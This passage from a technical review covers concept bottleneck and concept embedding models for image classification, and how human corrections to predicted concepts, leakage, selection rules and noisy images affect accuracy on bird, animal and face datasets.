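On face images, correcting concepts helped the CEM far more than any other model. Sequential and independent scalar models improved only mildly, as expected, since six correct concept labels still leave four possible classes. The hybrid model hardly responds to corrections, and after several corrections it fell behind even the scalar models.

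On the bird dataset, CUB, fuzzy scalar models other than the sequential one tend to respond better to corrections than the CEM does, according to the paper's appendix. The abstract's claim that corrections help a CEM more than a standard bottleneck model therefore holds for the faces, where the concepts are incomplete, but not for the birds.

Without RandInt, the CEM responded much less to corrections, and Parisini and colleagues describe the response of such models as mild. The hybrid model still fell short of the CEM when RandInt was added to it. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the group switched to a smaller backbone, ResNet-18.

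The group then deliberately set concepts to the wrong value to imitate an expert who makes mistakes. The scalar models quickly lost accuracy. The CEM lost little accuracy after a few wrong values but more as they accumulated, while the hybrid model hardly changed.

### Protection from mistakes, or weak dependence on concepts?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that users can trust a CEM to handle a few accidental mistakes. They suggested that the wrongly selected vector still carries information about the class. For example, if a birdwatcher mistakenly marks a raven as small, the "absent" vector for "large" may still contain other signs of a raven.

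But a model could also withstand wrong values because its class prediction depends little on the concepts. The hybrid model, for example, withstood wrong values best of all but responded weakly to corrections, which the 2022 paper rightly treats as a defect.

For a single concept, the effects of a right and a wrong intervention are both proportional to $\Delta = w \cdot (\hat{c}^+ - \hat{c}^-)$. As in the raven example, correcting the concept to "present" changes the class score by $(1 - \hat{p})\Delta$, while wrongly setting it to "absent" changes the score by $-\hat{p}\Delta$. Reducing $\Delta$ to limit the damage from mistakes therefore weakens corrections in the same proportion.

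A CEM could do better than this because its vectors depend on the image. $\Delta$ could be small when the photograph shows the concept clearly, since a value that contradicts it is then probably a mistake, and large when the photograph is ambiguous and a person's answer is more useful. This would protect against mistakes in a way that a scalar model with a linear label predictor, whose $\Delta$ is a fixed weight, couldn't. The 2022 curves average over all the images, so they can't confirm that CEMs behave this way.

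*Towards More Holistic Interpretability* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025) reports more informative numbers from Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a collection of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts. Correcting every concept raised the scalar model's accuracy to nearly 100%, so the 85 true labels are almost enough to identify the animal. The CEM's accuracy rose only from 76.23% to 80.37%. Setting every concept to the wrong value lowered the scalar model's accuracy to nearly 0% and the CEM's to 55.60%.

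The first pair of results is hard to explain as protection from mistakes, because the CEM misclassified almost a fifth of the animals even when the supplied concept values were all correct and sufficient to identify them. The second pair shows much more than tolerance of an occasional mistake. The model classified more than half of the animals correctly when all 85 of its stated concepts were wrong, so it must be getting much of its answer from elsewhere in the vectors.

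Huang and colleagues proposed a different model, the lightweight disentangled concept bottleneck model (LDCBM). It has one number per concept, like the original bottleneck models, but it adds a training penalty on the backbone's filters, the units that each respond to some visual pattern. The method measures how strongly the filters' responses correlate across images and divides the filters into groups $A_1, \dots, A_K$, with $K = 16$ for birds. The penalty is

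$$L_g = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{S_k^{\text{intra}}}{S_k^{\text{inter}}},$$

where $S_k^{\text{intra}}$ is the similarity between filters within group $k$ and $S_k^{\text{inter}}$ is their similarity to filters in other groups. Minimising it makes filters in the same group respond alike and filters in different groups respond differently. The aim is for each concept to rest on a coherent set of visual patterns instead of on scattered parts of the image.

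A later version of the paper, *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, compares the models on birds, animals and faces. On birds, LDCBM and the CEM started with almost the same accuracy, 68.7% and 68.8%. LDCBM's accuracy then rose more with correct concept values and fell more with wrong ones, and the pattern was similar on the other two datasets. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that less information bypasses the concepts in LDCBM, though they say it isn't a direct measurement of leakage.

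This comparison supports the second reading, but less strongly than it may seem to, because LDCBM is a scalar model and any scalar model would respond strongly when somebody sets all its concepts. Stronger evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' test of both designs together, in which adding the filter penalty to a CEM widened the range of its accuracy under interventions by about 20%. So a CEM's weak response isn't simply an unavoidable result of using vectors.

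They also masked the backgrounds of the photographs. On AwA2, this lowered the CEM's concept accuracy only from 94.1% to 91.2%, but its class accuracy fell from 77.4% to 37.1%. The scalar model's class accuracy fell less, from 75.4% to 45.2%, and LDCBM's fell least, from 75.9% to 54.2%. So some of the extra information in a CEM's vectors seems to come from the background, which a person checking the animal's concepts would have no reason to examine.

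Other evidence for weak dependence is more ambiguous. The CEM trained on only 28 bird concepts classified 76.8% of the birds correctly, compared with 77.1% when trained on all 112. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present this as a saving in annotation. Parisini and colleagues cite the same series of tests, in which up to 90% of the concepts were missing, as evidence that the CEM relies on leakage. But a related test by Huang and colleagues suggests that a model can keep most of its accuracy with few concept labels and still depend on its concepts. With a tenth of the usual labels, the CEM's accuracy on birds fell from 68.8% to 59.4%, while that of LDCBM, which responds more to interventions, fell only from 68.7% to 63.5%.

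The protective reading is more convincing where the concepts are incomplete, as on CelebA, because the model then needs the extra information in its vectors. But Espinosa Zarlenga points out that preserving this information during an intervention isn't enough. The part of the bottleneck that represents a concept must also be well localised, and the label predictor must respond when that part changes. On CelebA, the CEM with RandInt met these conditions well enough for corrections to help greatly.

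It is less clear whether the CEM tested on AwA2 was trained to respond to corrections. Huang and colleagues do not mention RandInt, and their curves come from a single training run of each model. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) remarks that supervised models with concept vectors typically respond poorly to interventions unless they are specially trained. If the AwA2 model was trained without RandInt, its four-point gain was measured on a CEM that lacked the component meant to make corrections work.

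## Making each correction count: training, selection and related concepts (2023–2024)

An intervention curve ends where a person has checked every concept, but few users will check them all. On CUB, that would mean checking 112 concepts for each photograph. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, calculated from the dataset's records that an annotator spends about 0.7 seconds on each concept, so a full check takes around 80 seconds per bird. The same amount of time would cost much more for medical images that need a radiologist rather than a crowdworker.

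Most of that effort would change nothing, because the independent bird model from 2020 got only 3.4% of its concepts wrong, or about four out of 112. A person who checks them in random order will mostly confirm correct predictions. But in tests by Shin and colleagues, a single wrong concept raised the average class error by 25%. Koh and colleagues had already asked in 2020 whether a model could request the most informative concepts for a particular image, and whether it could learn from past corrections. Other researchers took up both questions over the next few years.

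### Choosing which concept to check

Shin and colleagues compared several rules that give each concept a score and send the person to the highest-scoring one first. The simplest rule looks for uncertainty. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted probability of concept $i$, its score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|\hat{p}_i - 0.5|},$$

so the person starts with the concept whose probability is closest to one half.

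An uncertain concept may have no bearing on the class, however. Another rule therefore scores each concept by the expected change in the class prediction. Let $\hat{y}$ be the model's current probabilities for the classes, and let $\hat{y}_{i=1}$ and $\hat{y}_{i=0}$ be its probabilities after someone sets concept $i$ to "present" or "absent". The score is

$$s_i = \hat{p}_i\, D(\hat{y}_{i=1} \,\|\, \hat{y}) + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, D(\hat{y}_{i=0} \,\|\, \hat{y}),$$

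where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. Nobody knows the person's answer in advance, so the formula weights the two possible changes by the model's own probability for each answer.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose a raven stands in long grass. The model gives "black legs" a probability of 0.5 and "large" a probability of 0.2, and it puts 20% on "raven" and 80% on "crow". The uncertainty rule selects "black legs". But both species have black legs, so either answer leaves the class probabilities where they were, and the expected change is 0. If setting "large" to "present" would raise "raven" to 90%, and setting it to "absent" would lower it to 10%, the expected change for "large" is

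$$0.2 \times 1.15 + 0.8 \times 0.04 \approx 0.26.$$

The expected-change rule therefore selects "large", which is the correction that repairs the prediction.

Both rules tend to miss confident mistakes. If the model had given "large" a probability of 0.01, the uncertainty rule would have ranked it near the bottom, and the expected-change rule would have given only 1% weight to the answer that fixes the error. Shin and colleagues also tried a rule that picks the concept with the largest actual error. It did very well, but it needs the true labels, so nobody could use it in practice.

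On CUB, correcting 20 concepts in random order lowered the class error by less than 4 percentage points, while correcting the 20 most uncertain concepts lowered it by more than 16. Halving the error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 when starting with the most uncertain concepts.

Those figures count single concepts, which exaggerates the rule's advantage, because a person who has looked at a wing can settle all its possible colours with one answer. When Shin and colleagues counted groups of related concepts instead, halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the uncertainty rule. That is still a saving of about a third, but a birdwatcher would probably not see the reduction from 43 concepts to 12.

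The expected-change rule did best on SkinCon, a collection of 3,230 photographs of skin disease with 22 concepts in these tests. Its lead over random order was smaller there than the gains on birds. The rule needs more computation because the label predictor runs $2k + 2$ times for $k$ concepts. For 112 concepts, that is 226 runs of about 0.03 milliseconds each, or 7 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 0.7 seconds a person needs for one answer.

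In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) had combined the two ideas in a rule called CooP, which adds a concept's uncertainty to its influence on the class prediction. They reported accuracy gains of 5–10% over competing methods with only five questions per image, on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. Like the expected-change rule, CooP favours concepts that could change the prediction a lot, but the change may not be towards the right class.

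Many images need no corrections. When Shin and colleagues let a batch of images share one pool of corrections, instead of giving each image the same number, the total error fell faster.

### Answers that clash with the training labels

Choosing which concepts to correct first does not help if corrections make the model's predictions worse. On SkinCon, correcting concepts increased the average class error of the sequential and joint models under every selection rule. Shin and colleagues suspected that the 22 concepts were too few and that the models relied on leakage, which a correction removes.

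On CUB, Shin and colleagues found two problems with the way researchers run these experiments. One concerns body parts that the photograph doesn't show. Some experimenters set the concepts for these parts to "absent", as the appendix of the 2020 paper describes. For a black tern whose wings are out of view, for example, this contradicts the species-wide label "black wings". To measure the effect, Shin and colleagues took only images on which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. The class error kept rising as they intervened and ended at more than seven times its starting value.

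The other problem is the majority vote that gives every bird of a species the same labels. When Shin and colleagues trained models on the original labels, which describe the individual photograph, corrections in random order or in order of uncertainty raised the class error. Even the rule that uses the true labels to find the worst mistakes helped for only about the first ten corrections, after which the error began to rise.

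This is a serious caveat for nearly every result on CUB, including those below. Most black terns have black underparts, for example, but some in the dataset have white ones. If a birdwatcher truthfully tells a model trained on majority labels that such a bird has white underparts, the prediction can move away from "black tern". The model is more likely to get the species right if the birdwatcher wrongly says "black". Shin and colleagues point out that the same practice would be unfair if the concepts described people.

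### Training a model to use help

A selection rule chooses which concepts to correct but leaves the model unchanged. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argued in *Learning to Receive Help* that the model should also be trained for the corrections it will receive. RandInt does this to some extent by correcting random concepts during training. But it penalises a class error equally no matter how many corrections the model has received, and it treats every concept as equally likely to be corrected.

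The team's intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM) is a CEM with one extra part, a small network $\psi$ called the policy. Its input is the current bottleneck and a record of which concepts a person has already corrected. Its output is a probability for each concept of being the next one to ask about. For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model computes its concept vectors and probabilities as a CEM does. Each group of concepts receives its true labels with probability 0.25, which gives the starting bottleneck.
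2. The procedure draws a number of further corrections, $T$, between 1 and a maximum that grows from 2 to 6 as training goes on.
3. The policy picks a concept, the dataset supplies its true label, and the model recomputes the bottleneck. This happens $T$ times.
4. The label predictor predicts the class twice, from the bottleneck at the start of the sequence and from the one at the end.

The loss for the class combines both predictions:

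$$L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{\text{CE}(y, \hat{y}_{\text{start}}) + \gamma^T\, \text{CE}(y, \hat{y}_{\text{end}})}{1 + \gamma^T},$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and $\gamma$ is usually 1.1. With one correction, the final prediction has 52% of the weight. With six, $\gamma^T$ is 1.77 and the final prediction has 64%. So an error costs more after help than before it, and the more help the model has had, the more the error costs. The loss doesn't compare the two predictions to see whether the corrections made things worse, which some later losses do.

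The policy learns partly by imitation. During training the true class and the true concepts are both available, so the team can compute which single correction would raise the probability of the true class most. They call this ideal chooser Skyline. For the misclassified raven it would pick the size. A second loss, $L_{\text{roll}}$, penalises the policy whenever its choice differs from Skyline's. The policy also learns from $L_{\text{pred}}$, because the team samples its choices in a way that lets gradients pass through them. The full loss is

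$$\lambda_{\text{roll}} L_{\text{roll}} + L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{concept}} L_{\text{concept}},$$

where $L_{\text{concept}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong concept probabilities.

The team compared IntCEM with a CEM of the same architecture, trained with RandInt, on the CUB birds and the CelebA faces. These are the percentages of correct classes, averaged over five training runs:

| Concept groups corrected | CEM, random order | CEM, CooP | IntCEM, random order | IntCEM, learned policy |
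|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, none | 79.0 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Birds, 25% | 84.1 | 89.1 | 88.5 | 94.1 |
| Birds, 50% | 89.7 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 99.2 |
| Birds, all | 96.8 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Faces, none | 31.0 | 31.0 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Faces, 25% | 33.3 | 38.8 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| Faces, 50% | 38.8 | 46.5 | 52.0 | 62.0 |
| Faces, all | 48.1 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

On birds, selection and training bring about equal gains. With seven of the 28 groups corrected, CooP adds 5.0 points to the ordinary CEM, and the new training adds 4.4 points when the order is random. Together they add 10 points. On faces, training matters more. The new training gives a lead of seven points before any correction, which grows to 22 points once all six concepts are correct.

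The ordinary CEM here, trained with RandInt, gained almost 18 points on birds, while the CEM tested on AwA2 gained only four points from 85 correct concepts. This fits the suspicion that the AwA2 model hadn't been trained to respond to corrections, though the comparison is loose because the datasets differ.

How much the learned policy contributes is less clear. According to the paper, the policy's choices are as good as CooP's or better. That is true or nearly true on birds, where CooP took IntCEM to 94.7% with a quarter of the groups corrected, but on faces CooP was ahead by about three points at both 25% and 50%. The team also trained an IntCEM on random sequences of corrections instead of sequences chosen by the policy. On faces it did far worse than the full IntCEM, reaching 53.4% with all concepts corrected. On birds and three other tasks, it did about as well as the full IntCEM when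 both received corrections in random order. The benefit on those four tasks, when corrections come in random order, therefore seems to come from practising sequences of corrections and from the heavier penalty for mistakes made after corrections, whichever concepts the sequences contain.

Part of the gain on faces must come from leakage. Scalar models stayed at around 30% even with all six concepts corrected, so to reach 70%, IntCEM's vectors must carry information about the two unlisted attributes. The team measured how much each concept's representation reveals about other concepts and found more of this leakage in IntCEM than in the CEM on four of five tasks. They suggest that it may be a healthy by-product of using vectors. But leakage can't fully explain IntCEM's advantage. On the fifth task, a version of the bird task with only 22 of the 112 concepts, IntCEM's average leakage score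 was slightly lower than the CEM's, yet its accuracy with all concepts corrected was higher, 96.5% against 91.5%.

IntCEM takes roughly twice as long to train, because one pass through the bird data took 65 seconds instead of 41 and training needed more passes on average. The team argues that the policy makes up for this by choosing concepts faster than CooP, but both choose in a tiny fraction of the time a person needs to answer. The concept probabilities also become a little less reliable. On birds, their ROC-AUC fell from 94.5% to 92.5%, and to 89.6% when the team raised $\lambda_{\text{roll}}$ from 1 to 5. The team thinks this happens because training with help available puts less pressure on the model to predict the concepts correctly without it.

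IntCEM's most worrying weakness is its sensitivity to wrong interventions. Its accuracy dropped sharply after only a handful of wrong values, and dropped further when the learned policy chose the concepts. The ordinary CEM lost less accuracy. This is expected, since a larger $\Delta$ strengthens right and wrong interventions alike. IntCEM also saw only true answers in training, so it could not learn to discount wrong ones.

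The team also tried these losses on scalar models. Models that passed probabilities to the label predictor did not improve, and those that passed raw scores improved only after many corrections and varied a lot between runs. The team attributes these poor results partly to the blocked gradient, which is also a drawback of RandInt in scalar models.

### Do the vectors reflect how concepts are related?

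In all the models so far, a correction changes one concept, or one group, and leaves the rest unchanged. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a yellow warbler whose main colour the model has got wrong. When a person corrects the colour to yellow, a yellow crown should become more likely too, but an ordinary bottleneck model keeps its old prediction for the crown, so the person has to correct that as well.

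A CEM has a vector for each concept, so it could help fix this if related concepts had similar vectors. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, tested whether they do. They used handwritten digits in which each digit always has its own colour, so that "digit 2" and "colour 2" are present in exactly the same images. For each of the 20 concepts, they averaged its CEM vectors over all training images in which it was present, then found the concept with the nearest average. This was the matching digit or colour for 87% of the concepts. Three other ways of representing the concepts found the right match every time, including one that simply lists the training images that have each concept.

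The 87% has a spread of 19 points across runs, so it may reflect a few bad runs. It is also unclear what the test measures, because nothing in a CEM's loss rewards placing related concepts close together, and its encoder could predict both members of a pair perfectly from vectors that lie far apart. But the bird results also show that the distances between vectors are a poor guide to which concepts belong together, because a concept's nearest neighbours changed considerably when Raman and colleagues retrained the model from different random starting points.

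This matters to anyone using those distances to spread a correction to other concepts. Raman and colleagues tried a simple rule that gives each uncorrected concept the average value of the most similar corrected concepts. If the tail is most similar to the wings and the body, and the person has said that both are grey, the rule makes the tail grey. The rule improved accuracy on birds when the similarities came from the lists of labels and the person had corrected between 20% and 80% of the concept groups, but it lowered accuracy by up to 10% when the similarities came from the CEM's own vectors. The rule depends heavily on good similarities because it discards what the encoder predicted from the image for the uncorrected concepts.

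### Letting one correction change the others

Concept realignment keeps the encoder's predictions and learns how to update them after a person corrects some of them. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small network between the concepts and the label predictor. The network takes all the concept values, including the person's corrections, and updates every value except the corrected ones. The label predictor then uses the updated values, as does the uncertainty rule that chooses the next question. If the answer about the wings has already made the belly's value nearly certain, the rule selects a different concept.

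The network needs no new labels. Singhi and colleagues train it by simulating sequences of corrections on the training images and penalising the difference between its output and the true concepts after each step. They can do this after the main model is finished, without changing that model.

They first tested it on sequentially trained scalar models. On birds, the model reached its final accuracy of 93.9% after about 16 corrected groups instead of 24. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, it reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19. A person could therefore skip about a third of the corrections. The paper also reports a reduction of over 70% in corrections, but that figure is for improving the concept predictions. Cutting the concept loss on AwA2 to a tenth took about 16 corrections with realignment and more than 60 without. Many of the concepts that realignment repairs evidently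 have little effect on the predicted class.

Realignment improved class accuracy less in models with vectors. Singhi and colleagues measured the area under each intervention curve, and realignment increased it by about 1.5% for the CEM on birds. For IntCEM, reducing the concept loss from 0.5 to 0.1 took 11 corrections with realignment and 20 without, but class accuracy again improved much less. On faces, which have few concepts and noisy labels, realignment added little to any model.

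The species-wide labels on CUB probably help here too, since a few answers can narrow down the species and therefore all the remaining concepts. If the labels described each photograph instead, the network could infer less from those answers.

Singhi and colleagues also found that the network adapts to the order of corrections used in training. A network trained with the uncertainty rule still helped when corrections came in random order, but less than one trained on random order. A network with a memory of the whole sequence of corrections was no better than one without it.

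Vandenhirtz and colleagues build the relations into the concept predictions themselves. Their stochastic concept bottleneck model predicts a raw score $\eta_i$ for each concept, where a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. Instead of a single list of scores, the encoder outputs a normal distribution over such lists, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The entry $\Sigma_{ji}$ states how strongly the scores of concepts $j$ and $i$ rise and fall together. If a person corrects concept $i$, which moves its score from $\mu_i$ to $\eta_i'$, the mean of every other concept $j$ moves to

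$$\bar{\mu}_j = \mu_j + \frac{\Sigma_{ji}}{\Sigma_{ii}}\,(\eta_i' - \mu_i).$$

This is the standard formula for a normal distribution when one of its variables becomes known. A matrix version handles several corrections at once.

In an example with invented numbers, the model sees a yellow warbler and gives "mainly yellow" a score of −1, which is a probability of 0.27, and "yellow crown" a score of −0.5, or 0.38. Both scores have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The person says that the bird is mainly yellow. The model converts this "yes" into the highest score within a confidence region around its own prediction. For a single concept and a 95% region, that is 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, so the score moves from −1 to 0.96. The crown's score then rises by $0.8 \times 1.96 = 1.57$, from −0.5 to 1.07, which is a probability of about 0.74, so one answer has corrected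 both concepts. A concept whose covariance with "mainly yellow" is 0, such as beak length, does not change.

The confidence region solves a problem with the older method, which set a concept's score to the 95th percentile of its training scores when a person marked it "present". If the model's own score is already higher than that percentile, a "yes" from the person would lower it and move all the related concepts in the wrong direction. The region guarantees that the score moves the right way and limits how far it moves.

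The model draws yes/no values at random from the resulting probabilities, keeping the person's answers fixed, and gives the label predictor these values instead of the scores. It then averages its predictions over many draws. Vandenhirtz and colleagues chose yes/no values to prevent leakage, so their model can't carry unlisted information in the way a CEM does. They report that it responds to corrections significantly better than related models on artificial data and on photographs, and that this also holds when the AI model CLIP supplies the concept labels instead of people.

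Either method can spread a correction too far. A male American goldfinch is mostly yellow but has a black cap. If the model has correctly predicted that the crown isn't yellow, correcting the bird to "mainly yellow" could reverse that prediction, and the person would then have to correct the crown too. Vandenhirtz and colleagues allow $\Sigma$ to depend on the image, which could weaken the link between these two concepts for birds like this one. They recommend this version over a single fixed $\Sigma$ unless the relations between concepts are constant.

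*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a third design. One network assigns a number, called an energy, to any pairing of image and class, image and concepts, or concepts and class, and a lower energy means a better fit. When someone corrects one concept, the model uses the image and the corrected value to find the most likely values of all the others. The same network can also estimate how likely one concept is given the class and another concept. Singhi and colleagues, whose work appeared a few months later, say that realignment is simpler, performs better and is easier to add to existing models, but realignment is their own method.

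### Using an answer again, or asking for fewer

None of these methods reuses a person's corrections on later images. If a model repeatedly mistakes large birds in shadow for medium-sized ones, the birdwatcher has to correct it each time. According to Vandenhirtz and colleagues, the method in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) stores past corrections in a memory and automatically reapplies them to similar images.

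How well this works depends on which images count as similar. A model that confuses ravens with crows may well represent them alike, and a stored correction to "large" could then turn a correctly classified crow into a raven. Reuse is safest when images with the same mistake also have the same right answer, as they might if one camera always produces the same shadow.

Another way to save effort is to decide in advance which concepts to label or check. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks concepts by their relevance minus their redundancy, which is how much they repeat what other concepts already provide. In one of its lists, "has a touch pad" has a relevance of 0.0370 and a redundancy of 0.0026, so it scores 0.0344 and ranks 312th. Such a ranking can show which concepts are hardly worth labelling or checking, but it is the same for every image. Under the uncertainty rule, a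 person might check the legs of one bird and the beak of the next.

None of these methods helps with a concept that nobody labelled. If the list for the crow and the raven leaves out size, the uncertainty rule will select the plumage or the beak for the birdwatcher to check, and a realignment network will infer one from the other. The birdwatcher can see that the bird is large but can't tell the model. Shin and colleagues measured the effect on artificial data. With a complete set of concepts, correcting all of them reduced the class error to zero, but with half of the concepts hidden, it stayed at around 13%. On SkinCon it stayed at around 29%. IntCEM can fill part of the gap from the image, as it did on the faces, but it still misclassified 30% of them when all six concepts were correct and the person could correct nothing more.

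## Corrections on noisy and unfamiliar images (2025)

The experiments so far used test photographs that resembled the training ones. Real cameras and scanners also produce images with specks, blur or odd lighting. Inputs unlike those a model trained on are called out-of-distribution. A person's help could matter most on such images, since a radiologist can often still read a noisy X-ray that confuses a model. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, appears to be the first study of how corrections affect predictions on out-of-distribution inputs.

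Their main test adds "salt and pepper" noise. The researchers randomly chose up to 10% of the red, green and blue values stored for an image's pixels, and set half of them to the maximum and half to zero. Before any correction, this noise, which they call subtle, cut a CEM's accuracy on birds from 76.7% to 9.7%, and a scalar model's from 71.0% to 14.4%.

Correcting every concept undid all of this damage in the scalar model. With all 112 bird concepts corrected, it reached 98.0% on both clean and noisy photographs. When trained on only 22 of the concepts, it reached 79.6% on both. The results on clean and noisy photographs have to match because a fully corrected scalar bottleneck contains only the concept labels.

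The CEM trained on the same 22 concepts reached 92.1% on clean photographs, 12 points above the scalar model, but only 44.6% on noisy ones, 35 points below it. Missing concepts can't be the whole reason for the drop, because the CEM also did much worse on noisy images from AwA2, a set of animal photographs, with all 85 concepts. It reached 98.9% on clean images and 44.8% on noisy ones, while the scalar model reached 99.5% on both. On birds with the full list of concepts, the CEM lost much less, reaching 98.8% on clean images and 96.1% on noisy ones.

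This CEM was trained with RandInt and gained almost eight points from corrections on the clean animal photographs. The CEM that Huang and colleagues tested on AwA2 gained only four, which strengthens the suspicion that it was trained without RandInt.

### How the noise survives a correction

Noise can have the same effect as the shadow in the earlier raven example. Suppose it changes the "present" vector for "large" from $(2, 0)$ to $(0.3, 0.8)$. After the birdwatcher's correction, the score (the first number minus the second) is $0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$, so the model still predicts "crow".

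Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. The vectors that let a CEM handle an incomplete concept set also carry the effects of the noise, and a correction doesn't remove those effects.

To look for this inside a trained CEM, the researchers plotted its bottleneck for each bird photograph as a point on a two-dimensional map. They used t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar lists of numbers close together. Clean and noisy photographs occupied separate regions of the map, even after the researchers had corrected every concept. t-SNE distorts distances, so the map can't show how much this separation matters to the label predictor. The drop from 92.1% to 44.6% is better evidence of that.

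The researchers also measured how uncertain the CEM was about each concept. The entropy of a probability $p$ is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1 - p) \log_2 (1 - p),$$

which is 1 when $p$ is one half and 0 when the model is certain. The entropies were clearly higher on noisy photographs, so a model's uncertainty gives some warning that an image is unfamiliar.

### Two requirements in conflict

The paper sets two requirements for a concept bottleneck model. Completeness-agnosticism means that the model should classify about equally well whichever concepts its training data happen to label. Let $f_{\text{tr}}$ and $g_{\text{tr}}$ be the label predictor and concept encoder trained with the available concepts, and $f_*$ and $g_*$ the same parts trained with a complete set. Then

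$$f_{\text{tr}}(g_{\text{tr}}(x)) \approx f_*(g_*(x)).$$

A set $C_*$ counts as complete here if $I(X; Y) \le I(C_*; Y)$, meaning that its labels are at least as informative about the class as the image is.

Bounded intervenability sets a minimum for what corrections must achieve. Let $S$ be any subset of the concepts, $c_S$ their true labels, and $\hat{y}_S(x)_y$ the probability that the model gives to the true class after someone has corrected the concepts in $S$. For every distribution of test images, the requirement is

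$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\hat{y}_S(x)_y\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[P(y \mid c_S)\big].$$

The right-hand side describes an ideal classifier that receives only the corrected labels, not the image. A model that also receives the image should do no worse, even if the image is poor.

If crows and ravens are equally common and the only concepts are black plumage and a black beak, the ideal classifier gets half the birds right. A corrected model must therefore get at least half right, even on noisy photographs. If size is also a concept and the birdwatcher has corrected it, the model must always be right. With no corrections, the minimum is the share of the most common class, about 0.5% for the 200 bird species, so almost any model meets it.

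The requirements conflict because the first needs information from the image to reach the class prediction after every correction, while the second needs corrections to produce a familiar bottleneck even when the image is unfamiliar. A scalar model blocks that information and loses accuracy when concepts are missing, whereas a CEM lets it through. With the 22 bird concepts, concept labels alone allow about 88% accuracy, but the CEM reaches only 44.6% on noisy photographs.

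### MixCEM: fixed vectors with an adjustable addition

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose the mixture of concept embeddings model (MixCEM), which lets through more image-specific information when it is confident about a concept and less when it is not. For each concept, the model learns a "present" vector $\bar{c}_i^+$ and an "absent" vector $\bar{c}_i^-$ during training, and these stay the same for every image. To adjust each vector for a particular image, a separate linear layer computes a residual, $r_i^+(x)$ or $r_i^-(x)$, from the latent code.

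The model first adds the full residuals to the fixed vectors and computes the concept's probability $\hat{p}_i$ from the two sums, much as a CEM does. It then builds the vectors for the label predictor with only part of each residual:

$$c_i^{+} = \bar{c}_i^{+} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{+}(x), \qquad c_i^{-} = \bar{c}_i^{-} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{-}(x).$$

Mixing and corrections then work as in a CEM. The factor $1 - H(\hat{p}_i)$ gates the residual. During a correction, the gate has to keep using the model's original probability, because the corrected value of 1 would make the entropy zero and bring back the whole residual.

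At $\hat{p} = 0.5$, the entropy is 1 and the factor is 0, so the label predictor receives only the fixed vectors. A correction then makes the same change to the bottleneck for every image, as in a scalar model. At $\hat{p} = 0.95$, the entropy is 0.29, so the label predictor receives 71% of the residual. The factor is the same at $\hat{p} = 0.05$, because entropy is the same for $\hat{p}$ and $1 - \hat{p}$.

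In the raven example, let the fixed "present" vector for "large" be $(1.2, 0.4)$, and let the noise produce the residual $(-0.9, 0.4)$. Adding all of the residual gives the damaged vector from before, $(0.3, 0.8)$. But if the noise has also left the model uncertain, with $\hat{p} = 0.5$, the birdwatcher's correction selects the fixed vector, $(1.2, 0.4)$, so the score is 0.8 and the model predicts "raven". On a clear photograph, the residual might be $(0.8, -0.4)$, and a confident model would add most of it, moving the vector towards $(2, 0)$.

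Networks' predicted probabilities are often more extreme than their accuracy warrants, which would open the gate too far. The researchers therefore calibrate the probabilities after training by Platt scaling. The calibrated probability is $\sigma(a_i z_i + b_i)$, where $z_i$ is the raw score from which $\hat{p}_i$ is computed. They fit $a_i$ and $b_i$ to the concept labels of held-out validation images, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

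The fixed vectors also have to be good enough to use alone. The training loss is

$$L_{\text{task}}\big(y, f(g(x))\big) + \lambda_c L_{\text{concept}}(c, \hat{p}) + \lambda_p L_{\text{task}}\big(y, f(\bar{c})\big),$$

where $\bar{c}$ is a bottleneck that contains only fixed vectors, with the true labels deciding between "present" and "absent". The first two terms are those of a CEM. The third penalises mistakes made with every concept correct and no residual at all. Since the label predictor is linear, each fixed vector just adds a constant to each class score, so this term in effect trains an independent scalar model inside the larger one. It also targets the error after a full set of corrections directly, which RandInt does only loosely.

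MixCEM uses RandInt too. During training, it also sets each concept's residuals to zero at random with probability $p_{\text{drop}}$, so that the label predictor learns to work without them. At inference, it repeats this random removal 50 times and averages the predictions.

### Results on clean and noisy photographs

The researchers used the birds, the animals, the CelebA faces and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. CLIP labelled the CIFAR-10 images for 143 concepts. To make incomplete tasks, the researchers kept only a random 22 of the bird concepts and nine of the animal concepts, including "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce". They also tested a probabilistic concept bottleneck model (ProbCBM), which represents concepts as vectors but replaces a corrected concept's vector with a learned constant.

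These are the percentages of correct classes on the two incomplete tasks, before any correction and after correcting every concept, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | Birds, clean | Birds, noisy | Animals, clean | Animals, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
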